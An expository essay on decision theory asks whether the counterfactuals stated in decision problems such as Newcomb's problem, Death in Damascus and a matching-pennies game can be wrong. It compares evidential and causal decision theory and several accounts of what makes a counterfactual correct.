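# Whether the counterfactuals stated in a decision problem can be wrong, and how to re-interpret them

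## The parts of a decision problem and two ways to value an act

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know everything that bears on the choice. Philosophers and economists work on it largely through decision problems, which are short descriptions of imagined situations that specify what the agent can do, what it knows, and what it stands to gain or lose. The description usually also includes claims about what would happen if the agent chose each option, although the agent will choose only one. Philosophers call these claims counterfactuals. Sometimes the author of the problem writes them out, and sometimes a payoff table or a causal diagram implies them. Most readers accept them as they accept the sums of money in the story, but it is not obvious that they should, because an author who invents a situation may still be wrong about what would happen in it.

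The word "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, since the "if" clause need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example that if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. Someone might say this to argue that Jones did ingest arsenic. This matters here because a person who is still deliberating does not know which of her "if" clauses will turn out true.

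### Acts, states and expected utility

A decision problem has acts, which the agent chooses among, and states, which are the ways the world might be in respects that matter to the result. An act and a state together yield an outcome. The payoff, or utility, of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The agent's credence in a state is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent believes the state obtains. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by the corresponding credence.

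Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He values studying and passing at 1, studying and failing at −8, passing without studying at 5, and failing without studying at −2. He reasons that not studying is better if he is going to pass (5 against 1) and also if he is going to fail (−2 against −8). Not studying therefore dominates studying, meaning that it has the higher payoff in every state, so he decides not to study.

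His mistake is to ignore that studying affects whether he passes; the four payoffs are correct. Suppose he is 90% confident of passing if he studies and 20% confident if he doesn't. Then studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts, and decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence is required.

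The disagreement is over how to read "if" in "the student's credence that he passes if he studies". On one reading, this is a conditional probability, P(pass | study), the credence he would have in passing on learning that he studies. On the other, it is his credence in a counterfactual, that if he were to study, he would pass. Robert Stalnaker proposed the second reading in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print. Their *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981) holds that a rational person weighing a major decision asks of each act what would happen if she performed it.

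Studying is evidence that the student will pass because it helps the student pass, so the two readings agree in this case. They can differ in others. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it has no effect on the next toss. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give an example that involves an act. A sensible agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. An onlooker who learns that she took the $1 should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. Yet if she were simply to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would end up with $99 less.

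Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by conditional expectation, written E(U | act), which is the average payoff the agent expects on learning that it performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by counterfactual expectation, written E(U | do(act)), which is the average payoff the agent expects if it were to perform the act, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Brian Hedden has suggested renaming CDT "counterfactual decision theory", but J. Dimitri Gallow thinks the change is unnecessary. The broader name is still useful for any rule that ranks acts by counterfactual expectation, whatever makes the counterfactuals true, because a person can accept such a rule and disagree with causal decision theorists about what would happen.

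### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two rules disagree comes from the physicist William Newcomb. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay and returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has since left, and nobody will touch the boxes before the agent chooses.

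| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist takes the weights from the predictor's record. The agent should be 99% confident that the opaque box is full if she learns that she takes one box, but only 1% confident if she learns that she takes both.

E(U | one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

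E(U | both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing has a much higher conditional expectation. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the evidential agent's one-boxing, but that is a slip, and they give the right figure shortly afterwards for another agent with the same probabilities.) It would still have the higher expectation with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is q for both kinds of chooser, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q, so one box is worth more whenever q exceeds 0.5005.

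A causal decision theorist starts from the fact that what the agent does now has no causal effect on the contents of the opaque box. Let p be the agent's credence that the box is full.

E(U | do(one box)) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

E(U | do(both boxes)) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000 whatever the value of p, because the same p appears in both lines.

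Philosophers have argued the case for more than fifty years without agreement, and each side has an argument that its supporters find close to conclusive. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars and people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand, so if the only aim is money, one-boxing looks like the way to get it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues against this with the example of a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and can signal which choice would be better. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice before the signal comes. It is hard to see why the agent should act against the advice of someone who knows more and wishes her well. One-boxers are richer on average, but so are people who fly business class, and flying business class doesn't make people rich. On the two-boxers' view,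 those who took one box and found a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum.

A problem is "Newcomb-style" if an act in it is evidence about something the act does not cause. Such a problem does not need an uncanny predictor. For example, two prisoners, held apart, may each confess or stay silent. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. One prisoner is 80% confident that her partner, who is much like her, will do whatever she does. Counting each year as −1, her conditional expectation is −4 for confessing and −2.4 for silence, so an evidential decision theorist stays silent. A causal decision theorist confesses, because confessing shortens her sentence by at least a year whatever her partner does.

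### Conditioning and intervening

Causal graphs make the difference between the two calculations exact. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw Newcomb's problem with three nodes: the decision D, the prediction P and the utility U. Arrows run from D to U and from P to U, since the choice and the prediction together determine the payoff. A third link joins D and P because the predictor is usually right, but this link is not causal in either direction. The choice comes too late to influence the prediction, and changing the prediction would not change the choice. To get a graph in which every arrow is causal, MacDermott and colleagues add a common cause, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, with arrows to D and P.

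To condition on an act, the agent takes her probabilities over the whole graph, removes every possibility in which she does something else, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Learning that D is "one box" makes a one-boxing predisposition likely, which makes a prediction of one-boxing likely, which makes a full box likely. This inference goes backwards along the arrow into D, then forwards along the arrow into P. To intervene, the agent cuts the arrow into D and sets D by hand. She then recalculates only the variables downstream of D. In this graph, U is the only such variable, so P keeps the probability it had before.

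Suppose an agent starts with credence 0.5 that she will take one box. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Conditioning on taking one box raises that credence to 0.99, and conditioning on taking both lowers it to 0.01. Intervening leaves it at 0.5 whichever act she sets, so the expected value is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

MacDermott and colleagues also describe what evidence would support each kind of figure. For the conditional figure, it is enough to record what people like the agent choose and what they get. The interventional figure would require a randomised trial that assigns people to one box or two, run by an experimenter outside the system so that the predictor could not foresee the assignment. The one-boxers in the observed group would be rich, while the two-boxers in the trial would come out about $1,000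 ahead. Both results could be correct, and a person choosing for herself, with no experimenter to assign her choice, could not tell from either result alone which one describes what her own choice would bring.

### Backtracking

So far we have not questioned the counterfactual "if she took both boxes, the opaque box would be just as it is", but ordinary speech allows another answer. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example about two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. If he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack, who is habitually generous, would help him. The second line of reasoning backtracks, which means it goes from a different present to a different past that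 would fit it.

Lewis argues that each conclusion can be right in its own context, because counterfactuals are vague and context settles how to make them precise. We ordinarily keep the past as it was and suppose that Jim somehow swallowed his pride, and on this standard reading the backtracking argument is a mistake. Special contexts favour the other reading, for instance when someone has just spelled out such an argument and the listener cooperates by going along with it. On that reading, it is often more natural to say "there would have to have been no quarrel" than "there would have been no quarrel".

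Newcomb's problem can be read in the same two ways. Suppose an agent has taken one box and found the million. On the standard reading, if she had taken both, she would have had $1,001,000. On a backtracking reading, if she had taken both, the predictor would have to have foreseen it, and she would very probably have had $1,000. Anyone who uses the backtracking counterfactuals in the formula for counterfactual expectation gets the evidential figures, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and takes one box. Functional decision theorists reach the same figures by varying the output of the agent's decision procedure and not just the physical act. Whether causal decision theorists are entitled to hold the past fixed is a separate dispute.

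*Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English conditionals always behave as Gibbard and Harper need them to, though it concedes that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate how the conditional in their definition works. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether an agent should be guided by a conditional with the stipulated meaning.

### The same facts and a different "would"

Evidential and causal decision theorists both accept the four payoffs, the predictor's 99% record, and the fact that the predictor has already acted. They can even agree on what the agent will do and how much she should expect to get for it. Their disagreement doesn't come from evidential decision theorists believing in backward causation or causal decision theorists overlooking the predictor's accuracy.

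If she is almost certain to take one box, her credence p that the opaque box is full is about 0.99. If she is almost certain to take both, p is about 0.01. With these values, the two causal formulas give the following results, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| What the agent is all but certain to do | Act under valuation | Conditional expectation | Counterfactual expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
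| Take one box | One box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take one box | Both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| Take both boxes | One box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |

In each half of the table, the two theories assign the same value to the act the agent is going to perform and differ by $980,000 on the other act. For the confident one-boxer, the expected value of taking both boxes is $11,000 according to evidential decision theory and $991,000 according to causal decision theory. If she takes one box, what she finds in it is equally consistent with both figures.

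We cannot use dominance to choose between them either. Taking both boxes dominates if we hold the prediction fixed when comparing acts, but holding it fixed is already the causal theorist's way of imagining the act not taken. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that every method of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. A comparison that holds fixed the match between prediction and choice favours taking one box.

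Whoever writes a decision problem can plainly stipulate that a box contains a million dollars, or that a predictor is right 99 times in 100. Nozick's successors mostly stipulate only facts like these and debate the rest. Other writers also stipulate what would happen under each act, including the act that the agent, given what it is like, will never perform. Nobody in the story can observe whether that last stipulation is true, and it may fit poorly with the rest of the description. This raises the question of whether the writer settles what would have happened by stipulating it, or whether the reader has to work it out from what the rest of the description implies.

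## How a problem states counterfactuals and what it means for one to be wrong

A stated counterfactual is one that a problem's text, table or diagram asserts or assumes.

### Where the counterfactuals are

The plainest way for a problem to state a counterfactual is in an explicit sentence. *Timeless Decision Theory* gives the two-boxer's argument in Newcomb's problem with the explicit premise that the agent's choice is physically incapable of affecting what is in the opaque box. Strictly, this premise is about causes. To get from it to "if she took both boxes, the contents would be the same", the reader has to assume that whatever an act cannot affect would be the same whichever act the agent chose. This assumption is so natural that few people notice it, but a causal claim can be true when the matching counterfactual is false. Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) gives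 the example of overdetermination, where an act causes a good outcome that would have come about anyway. Suppose two people press buttons at the same moment and either press is enough to open a safe. If the problem tells one of them that "pressing your button will cause the safe to open", that may be true even though the safe would still have opened if that person had done nothing.

A payoff table can imply a counterfactual without any such sentence. In the problem called Death in Damascus, an agent in that city learns that Death is coming for her. Death's appointment book names the city where he will be, and the book is nearly always right. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Living is worth 100 to her and dying 0.

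| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* treats the columns of the table as causally independent of the choice, since Death's book is very accurate but "not magic". Anyone who compares the two rows within one column is then committed to the counterfactual that if she stays and dies, she would have lived had she fled. Whether the comparison is legitimate depends on what "independent" means. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, distinguishes three senses: the columns are logically independent of the acts if every combination is possible, probabilistically independent if learning the act would not change the probability of the column, and causally independent if the act has no influence on the column. In the case of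 Death's book, the columns are logically and causally independent of the acts, but not probabilistically independent. CDT requires causal independence and EDT requires probabilistic independence, so a causal theorist can use this table, but an evidential theorist would need to redraw it.

In a causal diagram, counterfactuals come from intervening on the act, and whoever draws the diagram decides which variables are downstream of the act. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* mentions the common practice of adding a node for the result of the agent's abstract algorithm, with arrows to the agent and to any simulation of the agent. Suppose two machines run the same program in a prisoner's dilemma. If we set the first machine's act directly, the second machine's act stays the same. Functional decision theorists instead set the algorithm node, which changes both acts. We could not determine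 which variable to set by watching the machines play.

An author can also replace the story with a function that assigns a payoff to every act, including those the agent doesn't take. If an agent can go left or right, for example, the function assigns a payoff to both.

| Act actually taken | What left would pay | What right would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 7 |
| Right | 4 | 7 |

An agent who goes left receives 4, and one who goes right receives 7. No agent receives the other two entries, so changing the 7 in the top row to 100 would not affect any agent's experience. Abram Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, discusses a theorem by Sam Eisenstat about learning agents. The theorem's set-up allows the same kind of change, because the counterfactual function "can be given arbitrarily".

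Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* uses a finer instrument, a function would_A for each act A. Given a world w, it returns a probability for each world w* that might result if the agent chose A. The counterfactual expectation of A is then

E(U | do(A)) = Σ_w P(w) × Σ_w* would_A(w)(w*) × U(w*)

In words, the agent considers each way the world may be, averages over what A would bring about there, and weights the result by her credence that the world is that way. The function would_A must give probability 1 to worlds in which she does A, but many functions meet this requirement. Given a world in which she takes one box and finds the million, a causal theorist's function for "both boxes" returns a world in which she has $1,001,000. Another function that meets the requirement puts 0.99 on a world where the opaque box is empty. The formula does not determine which function to use.

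### True by stipulation

The obvious reply to doubts about a stated counterfactual is that whatever a thought experiment states is true by stipulation. A physics student who is asked how far a frictionless ball will roll does not solve the problem by answering that no ball is frictionless. Likewise, if an author writes that the agent would have won by going right, that is true in the story, and a reader who denies it is talking about a different story.

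This objection is serious because decision theorists use problems to test theories. If readers could strike out any counterfactual they disliked, no problem could ever count against a theory. Evidential theorists could answer every alleged counterexample by asserting that E(U | do(act)) equals E(U | act). Causal theorists could dismiss Newcomb's problem by calling the predictor's record a coincidence. Philosophers have made similar moves before. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* surveys the responses to Newcomb-style challenges to evidential theories, starting with "allegations of incoherence and irrelevance". Such an allegation may be correct even when it is convenient, but it needs support beyond its convenience.

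One reply is that counterfactuals, unlike sums of money, depend on the other facts in a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Nelson Goodman's 1947 example of a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" depends on oxygen, the dryness of the match, the friction of the surface, the laws of chemistry and so on, with no obvious end. Suppose an author supplies all of these and then adds that the match would not have lit if struck. Readers will look for a fact the author forgot to mention, such as a strong wind. If the author insists that there is none, they will conclude that the author is wrong about the match.

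A similar thing happens in geometry. Someone who describes a triangle with sides of 3 and 4 may choose the angle between them freely. But once they have said that the third side is 5, the angle has to be 90 degrees, and they can no longer stipulate that it is 80.

The parallel is imperfect, though, as Goodman saw. To work out what would happen if the match were struck, we hold some facts fixed and drop others. We keep the oxygen, but we cannot keep the fact that the match is unlit. Goodman proposed keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match, but he found himself defining these as the facts that would still hold if it were struck, which is another counterfactual. So counterfactuals do depend on the other facts, but we have no agreed rule for deriving them from those facts. This hardly matters for the match, since everybody keeps the oxygen. But in Newcomb's problem, one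 side holds the contents of the box fixed and the other holds fixed the agreement between prediction and choice, and an author on either side can say that all the facts are respected.

When the facts leave a question open, an author may be free to stipulate the answer. Suppose nobody ever tosses a certain fair coin. Some philosophers believe in primitive counterfactual facts, or "counterfacts", which could include a fact about how the coin would have landed. If they are right, an author can stipulate that it would have landed heads, much as she can stipulate that it is made of silver. This view is controversial, and even if it is true, an agent in the story who knows only that the coin is fair should still give heads a credence of one half. If the agent is to bet confidently on heads, the author must also give the agent some way of knowing how the coin would have landed.

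A commenter on Demski's 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* objected to a proof about an agent's own choices because one step supposed something that conflicted with an earlier assumption. Demski replied that logic permits any supposition, because the conclusions hold only within it. To show that A implies not-not-A, for instance, one supposes A, then supposes not-A, and derives a contradiction. This seems right, and it supports both sides of the dispute over stipulation. An author may suppose whatever she likes, but she does not choose what follows from it. If she supposes both a mechanism and a counterfactual that the mechanism rules out, then in classical logic everything follows, including that each of the agent's options is the best one, so there is no longer a question to answer. A reader who wants to keep discussing the problem has to drop some supposition, and dropping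 the counterfactual may save most of the story.

Overriding a stated counterfactual means rejecting it and replacing it with another while keeping the rest of the problem. The stipulation objection does not rule this out in principle, but it requires the reader to say which other stipulation the stated counterfactual conflicts with and how.

### Four ways to be wrong

**Contradiction.** The simplest fault is that the counterfactual contradicts another stipulation. Suppose Newcomb's predictor cannot err, so that prediction and choice match in every possible situation. Then the agent cannot take both boxes and find the million, and it is a contradiction to add that she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. The contradiction disappears if the predictor is merely right 99 times in 100.

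J. L. Mackie went further and held that the situation, as its inventors intend it, "simply cannot occur", a remark that *Against Newcomb* (2025) quotes with approval. Maitzen and Wilson argue that the problem leads to a regress, so nobody can understand or solve it. If they are right, overriding one counterfactual with another would not repair the description.

Every theory counts contradiction as a fault, but theorists can disagree about which statements contradict each other. In the example of the two machines that run the same program, an author says that if the first machine had confessed, the second would still have stayed silent. A functional decision theorist finds this inconsistent with the machines' having the same program, and Yudkowsky and Soares give their diagnosis of CDT the heading "Impossible Interventions". A causal theorist can answer that we are supposing only that one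 machine momentarily departs from its program, not that the programs differ.

An author may present a counterfactual as a consequence of the set-up when the mechanism does not support it. The student who decided not to study made this mistake by reading his table as though studying had no effect on whether he passed. No school of decision theory defends his reasoning. An author can always say that the counterfactual was an additional stipulation, not meant to follow from the set-up. But then the mechanism is incomplete, and readers may fairly ask what else affects the outcome.

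There is less agreement about how closely a counterfactual must follow the mechanism. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* considers what would make a different decision consistent with the past. In Newcomb's problem, a different decision now requires a different past self, which involves a change in the predictor. By that standard, "she takes both boxes and the contents stay the same" ignores part of the mechanism. Causal theorists reject the standard because it relies on backtracking.

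**The wrong sense of "would".** A counterfactual can be true in one sense and still be no guide to choice. In the comments on his 2021 post, Demski separates linguistic counterfactuals, which people use in conversation, from decision-theoretic ones, which an agent uses to plan. People who say "if it had rained, we would not have come" know that they came, so they can't be stating what they now expect on learning that it rained. Demski suggests that they are stating what they would have expected before they set out. That makes the sentence true and useful in conversation, but it isn't meant to guide a choice.

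Another commenter there proposes reading a causal counterfactual as a promise that if someone manages to do X and only X, exactly the stated effects will follow. Even a perfectly reliable promise of this kind can be of little use to someone who never manages to do only X. A person whose choice reveals her character to a predictor may be in that position.

Causal theorists correct counterfactuals too, as opponents of CDT do. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend CDT in cases involving deterministic laws by arguing that only some counterfactuals are relevant to deliberation. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Williamson and Sandgren blame CDT's bad advice in such cases on the standard method of assessing certain counterfactuals, not on CDT itself. Theorists on both sides agree that "would" has more than one sense but disagree about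 which sense matters. Evidential theorists have the simplest position, since they can leave the author's counterfactual as it is without it affecting their recommendation.

**Incoherent belief.** The remaining fault occurs when we must suppose that the agent believes what the narrator says, but she could not reasonably believe it given everything else she knows. Death in Damascus illustrates both an uncontroversial and a controversial version of this fault.

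Suppose first that the agent expects a payoff of 90 if she were to stay and 90 if she were to flee, but accepts that the book already names exactly one of the two cities and that her choice won't change it. On the causal reading, her value for staying is 100 times her credence that the book names Aleppo, and her value for fleeing is 100 times her credence that it names Damascus. These credences sum to 1, so the two values must sum to 100. Hers sum to 180, which even a causal theorist will call incoherent.

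Suppose that she gives each city a credence of one half. Her values are then 50 and 50, which do sum to 100. Suppose also that the book is right 99% of the time whichever city she chooses. Then she should expect 1 whether she learns that she stays or that she flees. She values each option at 50, but she knows that she will take one of them and expects to end up with 1. Demski thinks that this is a defect in her beliefs, because counterfactual and conditional expectations ought to agree. He claims that someone can exploit an agent for whom they differ by offering her a suitable set of bets. The causal theorist sees no defect, because the 50 is a counterfactual expectation, the 1 is a conditional one, and the two need not agree.

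One can also object that it is incoherent to believe the correlation in a problem. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, reports that some philosophers think a deliberating agent should regard her acts as evidentially independent of the past. If they are right, supposing that she takes only the opaque box should not make an agent in Newcomb's problem more confident that it is full. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes. *Against Newcomb* goes further and advises anyone who believes she is facing Newcomb's problem to think again. On both objections, the narrator's story is consistent, but a reasonable person inside it would not believe it.

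### What would make a counterfactual correct

How we judge these accusations depends on what we think makes a counterfactual correct. On an objective view, a counterfactual is true or false regardless of what anyone believes about it. Philosophers have tried to explain its truth in terms of the possible worlds closest to ours, interventions on a causal model, or objective chances. On this view, an author's counterfactual is wrong if it is false of the world the author described.

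This makes sense of error, but it leaves open which facts to hold fixed. In a difficult case from Sidney Morgenbesser, somebody declines to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds true, but a rule that holds fixed only what happened before the refusal doesn't imply it, because the toss came afterwards. Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, because quantum mechanics leaves a minute chance of bizarre events in nearly every situation. If he is right, "she would have had $1,001,000" is false too, since the money might have tunnelled out of the box. This needn't trouble a decision theorist much, because a function like Gallow's returns probabilities and can assign tiny ones to the bizarre events.

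*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* presents Eisenstat's view, which gives up the search for objectively correct counterfactuals by analogy with probability. People inventing probability theory would have made little progress if they had first tried to settle the correct degree of belief for every situation. It was better to treat beliefs as subjective and look for constraints on them, such as P(not A) = 1 − P(A). Eisenstat likewise allowed a wide range of counterfactual beliefs to be rational and asked what coherence requires of them. The most permissive version requires little more than that a counterfactual about an act the agent actually performs should match what actually happens. Under this version, an agent may take one box or two in Newcomb's problem without being irrational.

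Demski was sceptical at first because he wanted to know what the correct counterfactuals were, and he gradually realised that Eisenstat did not think the theory needed an answer. He now accepts the subjective approach but rejects the permissive version, and he says Eisenstat came to agree with him about this. Demski wants further constraints that make counterfactual expectations agree with conditional ones in real situations, without defining one as the other. He says he has not worked out a detailed theory.

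On the subjective view, an author who states a counterfactual is describing what the agent believes. The author can give the agent strange beliefs, and a reader can object only if they are incoherent. A critic in the same comment thread thinks this standard is too weak. Demski's example there involves a bridge that a troll may blow up, where crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying put is worth 0. Demski says that an agent could start out believing that crossing would bring 10, cross, and find the belief confirmed. The critic describes a second agent who believes that crossing would bring −10 and therefore never crosses. According to the critic, this agent is also right, because the bridge would blow up if he crossed it. The critic also complains that a bare belief that crossing is good "ignores the information in the problem description". The complaint is fair,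 because when a problem describes a mechanism in detail, we would like the agent's counterfactuals to come from that mechanism, and coherence alone does not require this.

Jessica Taylor describes a more radical position, counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. On this view, there are only the acts the agent performs and the observations she makes. Before acting, the agent doesn't know which act she will perform, so several are possible from her position. For each one, she can ask whether a given result will follow, using the material conditional, an "if" statement that is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

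After the act, the material conditional becomes useless. *Decision theory*, an essay on how to compute "could" and "would", quotes an example about a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and never heated. Read as material conditionals, "if it had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" and "if it had been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true, because their shared first part is false. A nonrealist accepts this and says that there was nothing further to know about the butter. On this view, however, verdicts vary with the observer. Someone who can already calculate what the agent will do has different conditionals available and may be unable to say whether the agent chose well. Taylor came to regard this as the view's main problem, and grew more sympathetic to an account on which a machine that had chosen differently would have had a different program.

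Demski finds nonrealism close to Eisenstat's view plus the separate idea that an agent should work out the consequences of an act exactly as she would those of new information. Eisenstat's agent does not have to do this. She could prove that if she crosses the bridge, something bad happens, and still expect a good result if she were to cross.

Suppose the agent who took one box and found the million is told that she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. On an objective view the statement is true or false, and causal theorists say it is true. On Eisenstat's permissive view she may believe it or not, as long as her other beliefs cohere with it. On Demski's stricter view she should instead expect that taking both would have given her about $1,000, though he concedes that his arguments do not apply to acts that an agent never takes. For a nonrealist who reads "if" as the material conditional,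 the statement that she would have had $1,001,000 and the statement that she would have had $1,000 are both true, because she did not take both boxes.

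## A worked case: matching pennies against an opponent who sees your move

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a penny showing heads or tails. One player wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they differ. If they lay them down at the same time, each player's best strategy against a competent opponent is to choose at random, which wins half the time. In Demski's version, the opponent sees the agent's penny before laying down his own. The agent wins if the pennies differ, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The opponent copies the agent's penny and wins every round.

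Demski says the most direct way to write this game in the set-up of Eisenstat's theorem is to assign 0 to the act the agent takes and 1 to the other.

| Act actually taken | What heads would pay | What tails would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | 1 | 0 |

The agent only ever receives the 0s. The 1s are stated counterfactuals, according to which an agent that showed heads and lost would have won by showing tails.

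### How the agent chooses

The agent ranks acts by counterfactual expectation and takes its counterfactuals from the table. Before choosing, it doesn't know which row applies, because that depends on which act it will choose. Let q be its credence that it will show heads.

E(U | do(heads)) = q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q

E(U | do(tails)) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

Heads has the higher value when q is below 1/2, and tails does when q is above 1/2, so the agent picks whichever act it thinks it is less likely to take.

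| Credence that it will show heads | Value of heads | Value of tails | Choice | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Tails | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Tails | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Heads | 0 |

Suppose the credence in heads stayed at 0.6. The agent would show tails in every round, and after a long record of tails it would lower its credence. Once the credence fell below 0.5, the agent would switch to heads, and as heads accumulated it would raise the credence again. Other regularities break down in the same way. If the agent noticed that it was alternating, it would expect heads after tails, so it would show tails again. Its choices end up looking random, although it follows a fixed rule. Its credence in heads settles at 1/2, and so does its expected payoff for each act. That expectation would be correct in the ordinary game, but in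 this one the agent has received 0 in every round.

Demski points out that the agent may know that its conditional expectation is 0 for each act, but it doesn't use that knowledge when choosing. An evidential agent with the same information values both acts at 0. As long as heads and tails are the only options, this difference doesn't affect the outcome, because both agents lose every round.

### The option of not playing

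Demski then adds a third option, staying out of the game and receiving 1/4. The evidential agent compares 1/4 with 0 and stays out, so it collects 25 over 100 rounds. The agent that follows the table compares 1/4 with 1/2 and plays. It expects to make about 50 over the 100 rounds but makes nothing, when it could have had 25 for certain.

At this point Demski's post has the evidential agent "keep going after the illusory 1/2 expected utility". This looks like a slip, because the argument requires the CDT agent. A few lines earlier the post gives the evidential agent an expectation of 0 for each penny, and an agent with that expectation would take the 1/4.

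The third option adds a row to the table, for rounds in which the agent stays out, but Demski doesn't specify what the pennies would have paid in those rounds. If both would have paid 1, each penny is worth 1 minus the agent's credence that it will show that penny. The two credences cannot sum to more than 1, so at least one penny is worth 1/2 or more, and the agent always plays. If both would have paid 0, an agent already confident of staying out would value them at close to 0 and stay out. Demski's result holds in both cases if the agent starts out confident that it will play.

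### An unfair game or a wrong description

According to Demski, Eisenstat tends to call cases like this unfair environments. The payoff for each act depends on which act the agent actually takes, so that no agent can do well, and we cannot blame an agent for doing badly. Eisenstat's theorem gives conditions under which a learning agent will not envy another agent's actions. It assumes that the agent's expectation before it knows which act it will select matches its expectation for the act it selects. The unfair game violates this assumption, because an agent that has learned from its record expects 0 from playing and 1/2 from whichever penny it plays.

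It is reasonable to excuse some failures this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, accept that no decision theory can do best everywhere, because a problem could reward agents for using a rival theory. But they think it is much worse for an agent to lose voluntarily when it could have walked away without losing anything. In the two-option game, the agent cannot walk away. Once it can take 1/4 and leave, it is responsible for its poor result, and an evidential agent in the same environment gets 25.

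In each round, the table lists a payoff of 1 for some penny, but no agent could have collected it, because the opponent sees the move and an agent that shows that penny is in the row where it pays 0. A defender of Eisenstat's diagnosis might answer that the evidential agent did badly too, since it accepted 1/4 in each round, but that criticism relies on comparing the 1/4 with a payoff no agent could get.

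Demski thinks the table describes the counterfactuals badly. In a round where the agent showed heads, it could have got 1 by showing tails only if the opponent had seen tails and then played heads. Nothing in the game suggests that he would do this. The table's value of 1 would be correct if the opponent's penny stayed the same whatever the agent did, as it would if both players moved simultaneously, and it may be left over from that version of the game. It would also be correct if the agent could turn its penny over after the opponent had committed to his move, but the rules don't allow this.

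So the stated counterfactual conflicts with the mechanism described in the same problem. If we override the counterfactual, we replace each 1 with 0 and change nothing else.

E(U | do(heads)) = q × 0 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0

E(U | do(tails)) = q × 0 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0

The agent's credence about its own choice no longer matters. The agent expects 0 from playing and 1/4 from staying out, so it stays out and collects 25 over 100 rounds. It still chooses by counterfactual expectation, and the correction has not changed any payoff that an agent ever received for playing. Demski would like to exclude such tables in general by requiring that an agent be unable to correct its counterfactuals systematically.

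Causal decision theorists have good reason to accept the correction. In the causal graph for this game, an arrow runs from the agent's penny to the opponent's, and arrows run from both pennies to the payoff. Intervening to set the agent's penny to tails therefore also sets the opponent's penny to tails, which gives a payoff of 0. Yudkowsky and Soares state the general result that CDT, EDT and FDT all assign an act the same value if the act causes all its correlations with the other variables. The agent that forwent 25 was therefore a "CDT" agent only in Demski's broad sense, because it maximised counterfactual expectation using counterfactuals that don't follow from any causal graph of the game.

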